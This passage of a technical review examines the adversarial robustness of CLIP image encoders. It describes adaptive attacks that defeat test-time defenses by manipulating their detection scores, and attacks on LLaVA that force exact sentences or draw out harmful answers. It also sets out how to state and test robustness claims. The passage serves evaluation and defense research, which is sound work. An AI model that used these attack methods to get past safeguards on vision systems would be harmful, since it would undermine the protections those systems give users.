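Avoid does worse than Lure, which is a bit surprising because keeping the correction switched off would leave the attacker facing undefended CLIP, which PGD breaks almost every time. But raising the classification loss tends to make the drifts more consistent, so the two halves of Avoid's objective conflict. A targeted or early-stopped attack might reduce that conflict because it pushes the embedding less far.

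### The assumption that the defenses share

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) tested six recent, leading test-time defenses for CLIP and found that all of them fail under basic adaptive attacks. It traces the failures to a design choice the defenses share. Each one computes a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, then uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction.

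The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), targets the measurement by widening the range of values that attacked images can take, so the defense can no longer rely on the difference. It doesn't need the full gradient through the defense, which keeps the computation manageable, and attackers can add it to existing attacks to strengthen them. On 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various defenses.

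The mechanisms above fit this diagnosis well. TTC measures drift under noise, FPT-Noise the difference between two drifts, ATAC the consistency of drifts, and CSR the similarity to a blurred copy. The developers chose each measurement by looking at images from attacks that were not designed to control it. ATAC's consistency score separated clean images from ordinary attacked ones almost perfectly, yet the Avoid attack still cut ATAC's accuracy from 76.7% to 24.3%. Good separation on ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who optimises the same score.

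R-TPT is a less clear case. It has no yes-or-no gate, but it gives more weight to views with close neighbours, so an attacker could try to make the misleading views cluster together.

### Defenses published in 2026

New defenses have mostly refined the measurement. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that TTC is fragile under strong attacks, and attributes this to its hard threshold and to a counterattack guided by an image that the attacker has already corrupted. It proposes a counterattack guided by several views, with a strength that adapts to the damage. This may well help against stronger versions of ordinary attacks. But replacing the hard threshold with a smooth adjustment would also make the defense easier to differentiate, which might help an attacker who knows about it.

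*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) determines whether to correct each image, and by how much, from the image's drift under different noise levels and the instability of its prediction. It doesn't need the value of ε, which removes one of TTC's practical weaknesses, and it beats the strongest rival by up to 46.5 points. But an attacker can influence both measurements, and testing the method against an attack that controls them would reveal more about it than a larger gain over rivals.

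*Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) reports full results on 15 datasets for ten-step PGD at 4/255. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results with more steps showed that ten steps is a weak test.

*Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) compares its method with seven earlier defenses. On ImageNet, the method reaches 60.7% accuracy under attack, against 60.0% for R-TPT and 35.8% for TTC. On CIFAR-10, it reaches only 53.7%, against 82.1% for R-TPT. The attack was fairly mild, because it left undefended CLIP with 12.5% accuracy on STL-10, while other tests reduce that accuracy to about zero. The paper also plots how well its detector recognises attacked images on 16 datasets, but this test would need repeating with images optimised to evade the detector.

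### Attackers who do not know the defense

Some developers reply that the informed attacker is unrealistic. Sheng and colleagues argue that real attackers rely on public models and don't know what a particular operator has added. This argument has some merit, since someone who mass-produces attack images using public CLIP and sends them to many systems won't model each system's defense. A lightweight filter may be quite useful against that person.

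An attacker who doesn't know about the defense can still use attacks other than untargeted PGD, the attack that these defenses handle best. Nie and colleagues varied the attack objective on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. CSR kept 60.1% accuracy under the usual AutoAttack objective, 47.6% when the attack ignored labels and 45.0% when it aimed for a chosen wrong class. FARE stayed at about 46% under all three. An evaluation for uninformed attackers should therefore include all three objectives and report the lowest result. It should probably also include adversarial images that still work after flips, crops and rotations, because even an uninformed attacker might want images that remain effective after websites resize them.

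Secrecy is also hard to maintain. The TTC, R-TPT and CSR papers all link to public code, so an operator who installs one of these defenses can at best hide which one it is. There are few candidates, and an attacker could try several. The longer running time of adaptive attacks, which *ATAC* counts as a further benefit of its method, would deter few attackers, because the attacks took only about 0.65 seconds per image.

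A test-time defense can also be added to an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, which has some robustness of its own. At 1/255, adding TTC raised average robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9% for a FARE encoder and from 26.5% to 29.1% for a TeCoA encoder, again with an attacker who didn't know about TTC. The smaller gain for TeCoA makes sense because the counterattack relies on the encoder's sensitivity to small changes, which adversarial fine-tuning reduces. Against an informed attacker, the fine-tuned encoder is probably more dependable than the test-time defense. The combination could still be less robust than the encoder alone, because an attacker who can steer the correction may use it to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

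## What a claim of robustness must state and show

To make the claim "this encoder is robust" testable, a developer must state what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, which heads the claim covers, and what counts as an error. The developer must also name the reference point, which can be the true label or the system's own output for the clean image. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

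### The parts of a claim

Changing any one part can change the conclusion. Every row of the table describes the same encoder, FARE-4, the version of CLIP that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned without labels at a perturbation size of 4/255.

| What varies | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 45.9% average zero-shot accuracy at 2/255 | 32.4% at 4/255 |
| Attacker's knowledge | LLaVA caption score of 105.3 on images made against the original CLIP | 40.9 on images made against FARE-4 |
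| Head and task | 65.4% on NIGHTS similarity judgements | 14.2% on BAPPS similarity judgements |
| Definition of error | The attacker's exact sentence appears in 0 of 150 attempts | The caption score falls by 60% |
| Reference point | 50.2% on attacked PCAM images, judged by the true labels | Probably close to 100%, judged by its own clean answers |

FARE-4 does no better than guessing on PCAM, which has two classes, probably because it gives nearly every image the same answer. An evaluator who counts only the answers that an attack changes would therefore call FARE-4 almost perfectly robust.

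The reference point still matters a lot in less extreme cases. Suppose a classifier is right on 60 of 100 clean images and on 40 after an attack. Its robust accuracy is 40% measured against the labels, or 67% as a share of the images it originally got right. Measured against its own answers on the clean images, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, because the attack may or may not change its answers on the 40 images it originally got wrong.

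A complete claim gives enough detail for anyone to try to refute it. One might read: "With the standard prompts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, FARE-4 picks the labelled class for 33.3% of 1,000 attacked photographs. The attacker knows all the weights, may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and runs 100 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy and 100 with targeted DLR."

Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each query meets both conditions. A copy filter's secret threshold fails the second, because an attacker with the encoder can compute how similar several altered copies are to the original, upload them and see which ones the filter blocks. If each upload halves the range in which the threshold could lie, ten uploads narrow it to about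 a thousandth of its original width.

### Claims in order of strength

The table runs from the claim that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most.

| Claim | Evidence that suffices | Evidence often offered instead | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding is stable under one named embedding attack | Distances that have stopped growing with more iterations and restarts, compared with distances between unrelated images | A raw distance after ten steps | A rerun of the same attack that moves embeddings further |
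| The system is accurate on named tasks under task attacks | Strong attacks through each head and any defense | An embedding attack, or images made on an undefended encoder | A permitted attack that lowers accuracy clearly below the reported figure |
| It is also accurate on tasks not used in training | Task attacks on several kinds of head and data, chosen before anyone saw the results | More datasets for the same kind of head | A task of the stated kind on which accuracy collapses |
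| No head changes its decision if its boundary is more than η from the clean embedding | Proof that no permitted change moves the embedding by more than η | The largest movement that any attack found | A permitted image whose embedding moves further than η |
| The decision itself is certified | A proof that covers the deployed system, with the norm, radius and error probability stated | A certificate for a much smaller radius or another norm | A permitted image that changes a certified decision |

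Evidence for the claim in one row doesn't establish the claim in the next. For example, the DeACL version of DINO had 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an embedding attack but 2% under a task attack.

Claims about new tasks are hard to support because the tested tasks are only a sample. Suppose a developer drew 13 tasks at random from everything people do with an encoder, and the encoder passed on all 13. With 95% confidence, it could still fail on up to 21% of all tasks, since 0.79 to the power of 13 is about 0.05. The real uncertainty is larger because developers use public datasets, many of which resemble one another, rather than drawing tasks at random.

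Carlini and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate normally covers only a specific set of examples. If an evaluator certifies 800 of 1,000 test photographs, the share that could be certified among new photographs from the same source is an estimate, 80% give or take 2.5 points. A system can certify each new image, but this takes considerable computation. Even then, the certificate shows only that the decision won't change, not that it is correct.

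### An audit of the FARE claim

In their abstract, Schlarmann and colleagues claim "robustness on all vision down-stream tasks" that use CLIP. They name two families, zero-shot classification and large vision-language models such as LLaVA. The table lists what they tested with FARE-4.

| Test | Size | Clean result | Result under attack, at 4/255 unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, ImageNet | 1,000 images | 70.4 | 33.3 |
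| Zero-shot classification, 13 other datasets | 1,000 images each | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA, average over two caption and two question datasets | 500 images each | 65.0 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, same four datasets | 500 images each | 47.5 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA, forcing an exact sentence | 6 sentences, 25 images each | – | No successes |
| LLaVA, harmful requests | 40 prompts | 13 harmful answers | 15 at 16/255, 23 at 64/255 |
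| LLaVA, questions about whether an object is present | – | 76.3 (CLIP 84.5) | Not attacked |
| LLaVA, science questions | About 10,000 | 62.3 (CLIP 64.5) | Not attacked |
| Larger LLaVA, COCO captions | All images | 101.4 (CLIP 119.1) | Not attacked |

Every head on the list is either a set of text prompts or a language model. The list does not include image search, a similarity threshold, segmentation, depth estimation or a trained linear head. In their limitations, Schlarmann and colleagues leave "perception related tasks" to future work, which is hard to reconcile with the word "all".

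"All" more reasonably means "all the kinds of task that people commonly build on CLIP" than "every head that anyone might attach to CLIP". No useful encoder can be robust for every possible head, because one can build a head that reacts to the slightest movement of the embedding. To support the narrower claim, one would need to list the common kinds of task, run a task attack on several examples of each, and state what level of performance counts as robust.

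The missing level matters because some of FARE-4's results are poor. With FARE-4, OpenFlamingo's accuracy on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in images, falls from 18.6% to 2.9% under attack at 4/255. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, the original CLIP scores 62.6% on clean images, while FARE-4 scores 18.3% on clean images and 11.1% under attack. FARE-4 keeps more than half of its clean accuracy on EuroSAT, but that accuracy was already low, since guessing would score about 10%.

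The wording has a good defense, though. The parenthesis can be read as the definition of "all", and Schlarmann and colleagues attacked both families it names. FARE-4 did far better than CLIP in both, often where CLIP scored zero. There is also reason to expect the benefit to extend to other uses, since the training doesn't tie the robustness to particular labels, prompts or a language model. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues later attacked FARE encoders in landmark search, image filters and similarity judgements, and these encoders were much more robust than standard ones each time.

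This evidence supports the comparative claim that replacing CLIP's image encoder with FARE's makes a system harder to attack through small changes to images. It doesn't support the word "all", or show that the resulting systems are robust in absolute terms, since the averages in the table fall by 47% to 70% at 4/255. The claim also covers only attacks on images. *Robustness in Both Domains*, which Schlarmann co-wrote, proposes separate training for CLIP's text encoder because that encoder is vulnerable too.

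A second strong claim in the abstract is that stealthy attacks on users of these models are "no longer possible" with the new encoder. The evidence is the 150 failed attempts to force an exact sentence. However, the version trained at 2/255 produced the attacker's sentence in 3 of 150 attempts at 4/255.

### Sampling error

Most published results for robust encoders come from 1,000 images per dataset or fewer. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives an attack, the 95% margin of error is about

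1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy, this is 3.1 points for 1,000 images, 4.4 points for 500 and 20 points for 25. The formula becomes unreliable close to 0% or 100%.

Comparisons can be more precise if both encoders are tested on the same images, because only the images on which one survives and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose encoder A survives on 520 of 1,000 images and encoder B on 500. If A alone survives on 40 images and B alone on 20, the difference is 2.0 points with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so A is probably better. If those counts are 160 and 140, the difference is the same but the margin is 3.4 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only averages.

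The margin of error accounts for chance in which images were sampled, but not for vulnerable images that the attack failed to break. A result of 50% ± 3 therefore estimates an upper bound on robustness. A better attack might lower it to 30%, and testing more images with the same attack would not reveal this.

### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues listed checks that can show when a good score is due to a weak attack. Several of these checks need small changes for encoders.

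Running an attack for longer shouldn't make it weaker, so the evaluator can keep doubling the iterations until accuracy stops falling. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests starting with at least 1,000, because no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 iterations but not 1,000. But APGD's step sizes depend on the planned number of iterations, so a run of 200 isn't an extension of a run of 100 and may miss an image that the shorter run broke. The evaluator should count an image as broken if either run succeeds.

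Accuracy should also reach zero once ε is large enough. At ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including one that the classifier assigns to a different class. If accuracy stays above zero, either the attack is failing or the classifier assigns every image to the same class.

An evaluator could run a similar check on an embedding attack, without labels, by setting ε to 255/255 and using the embedding of a second photograph as the target. A perfect attack would reach a cosine similarity of 1, because this ε allows it to change the first photograph into the second. If the attack stalls at 0.8, its search is getting stuck. That doesn't prove that it also gets stuck at 4/255, but it is a reason to try more restarts or another loss.

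Attacks without gradients shouldn't beat attacks with them. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image, because averages can hide a problem. If a gradient attack and Square Attack both leave 50% accuracy but each breaks 100 images that the other missed, the gradients are probably misleading on some images. They also suggest three other comparisons:

- an attack that sees only the system's final decision
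- images made on a similar model, which for a robust encoder should include another robust encoder
- at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size for each image

Before relying on a new attack, the evaluator should try it on a model with a known result. FARE-4, which has 33.3% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at 4/255, is a better choice than undefended CLIP, which is too easy to break. An attack that leaves FARE-4 with 45% accuracy in that setting is too weak to support a claim about a new encoder.

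Researchers should report clean performance alongside every result under attack, because an encoder can be stable but useless. Results on PCAM and EuroSAT show that an encoder can come close to this on individual datasets even when its average performance looks good.

Passing all these checks doesn't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and Croce and Hein later found that even researchers who tried to follow it could fail to evaluate their defenses properly. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen attacks by reading the paper for reasons the defense might fail, then studied its code. Publishing code and weights makes such scrutiny much easier. According to Carlini and colleagues, one team that examined published defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.

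### Photographs that fool an encoder unaltered

An attack within ε tests only small changes to a given photograph, but users also submit odd photographs that nobody has optimised to fool a model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, on such images. One dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs that people classify correctly about 90% of the time but standard ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong. Another, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, for example on a sticker.

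The adversarially trained encoders averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below standard CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer family of image-text encoders, did best in nearly every test. Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can make natural failures worse.

Jia and colleagues' averages compare six fine-tuned encoders with three of OpenAI's, so differences in size or architecture may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would compare each robust encoder with the one it started from. The 2024 results allow this for a similar dataset, ImageNet-R, which has paintings, toys and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. Without any attack, FARE-4 scored 80.2% on it and the CLIP encoder it started from scored 87.9%. These scores make the direction of their finding plausible.

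These photographs don't refute a claim of robustness to changes up to 4/255, because they fall outside that threat model. But someone choosing an encoder for a content filter should care about both kinds of attack, since holding up a handwritten sign takes less skill than running APGD.

### Common edits

People also compress, blur and brighten pictures without meaning any harm. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far nine such edits move the embeddings of six CLIP and DINOv2 models. For each photograph, they apply an edit at several strengths and rescale all the embeddings, including the clean one, to length 1. They then compute two main scores, both of which run from 0 (no movement) to 1:

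Cosine score = (1 − smallest cosine between any two of the embeddings) / 2

DivergenceRadius = radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings

The scores differ when embeddings scatter in several directions. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so the cosine score is only 0.75, while the smallest ball around them has a radius of 1. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because they think a metric should give its worst value to evenly spread embeddings.

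Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was consistently more stable. Under JPEG compression, DINOv2 had the smaller average radius, 0.038 against 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14, a model of the same size. Under defocus blur, CLIP was more stable, with a radius of 0.108 against 0.146. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 65.1% under compression and to 59.0% under a glass-like blur.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, so Liu and colleagues could predict it from the radius. In the DINO experiments, by contrast, embedding attacks did not predict task failure well. The results probably differ because nobody chooses the direction in which an edit moves the embedding. A radius of 0.084 means that at least one compressed copy lies 0.084 or more from the clean embedding. In the worst direction, that distance would be enough to change the answer in the earlier two-prompt example,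 yet compression lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points.

A more basic weakness is that the metrics give a perfect score to an encoder that ignores its input, because Liu and colleagues require one whenever all edited copies have the same embedding as the original. They prevent this in their own training method by adding a term that keeps clean embeddings near their original positions. Anyone who uses the metrics to rank encoders also needs to measure how useful the encoders are.

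Tests with ordinary edits are also unlikely to find rare failures, so testers use attacks, which search for them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Judging robustness from gradients

A proposal from November 2026 needs no attack at all. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, start from the idea that a robust model reacts to the shapes in an image, while a fragile one reacts to scattered pixels. Their method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), works as follows:

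1. Take a few unlabelled public images, usually ten.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss for the model's own predicted class.
3. Keep the sign of each gradient entry and usually discard its size.
4. Smooth the image and the gradient map, then mark the strongest edges in each.
5. Measure how well the two sets of edges overlap, and average over the images.

One of their overlap measures is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the combined number of edge pixels in the two maps. If each map marks 100 pixels and they share 40, the score is 80/200, or 0.40.

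Wang and colleagues found that, across 38 models, SGA put 84% of pairs in the same order as attacks did, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring seven CLIP-type models took about 20 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a single large classifier. When they shuffled the positions of the gradient entries, agreement fell to 62%, so the spatial pattern carries information.

The method is weaker for the models relevant here. On the seven CLIP-type models, agreement was 77% to 80%, so four or five of the 21 pairs were in the wrong order. On five models that write text, agreement was 70% to 76%. Vision transformers, which most CLIP encoders use, gave more fragmented gradient maps than convolutional networks did.

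The two methods disagree most clearly on TeCoA-4, which a 50-step PGD attack ranked first among the seven and SGA usually ranked fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods may capture different properties. A simpler explanation is that SGA is wrong about this model, since TeCoA-4 also beat TeCoA-2 and both FARE encoders on ImageNet at 4/255 in Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger test.

SGA also has 4,608 possible settings. Choosing the best setting with knowledge of the correct ranking raised agreement to 98%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of the method's potential. But five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so with thousands of settings, one may well come close to the correct ranking by luck. SGA could also give developers an incentive to train a model's gradients to follow edges, and it isn't known whether this would make the model harder to attack.

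An SGA score has no ε or error rate, so it can't show that a system withstands an attack. It can show only that one model in a group may be more robust than another. Wang and colleagues present it as a first screening step before attacks or certification, which seems the right use. For instance, it could help decide which of 50 training checkpoints to attack first.

### The lack of a shared ranking

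Robust encoders don't seem to have a public leaderboard comparable to RobustBench. Wang and colleagues could take AutoAttack results for ordinary classifiers from RobustBench but had to run their own PGD attacks on the CLIP-type models. The closest thing to a common standard is the 2024 protocol with ImageNet and 13 other datasets, which several later papers reuse with different attacks under the same name.

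A ranking built only on that protocol would favor encoders that do well with text prompts. A more useful ranking would test every encoder with the same set of heads, such as prompts, a similarity threshold, a segmentation layer and a language model, and list clean and attacked results for each head. Its maintainers would also publish the attacked images and accept new attacks from outsiders, so that a score could fall after publication.
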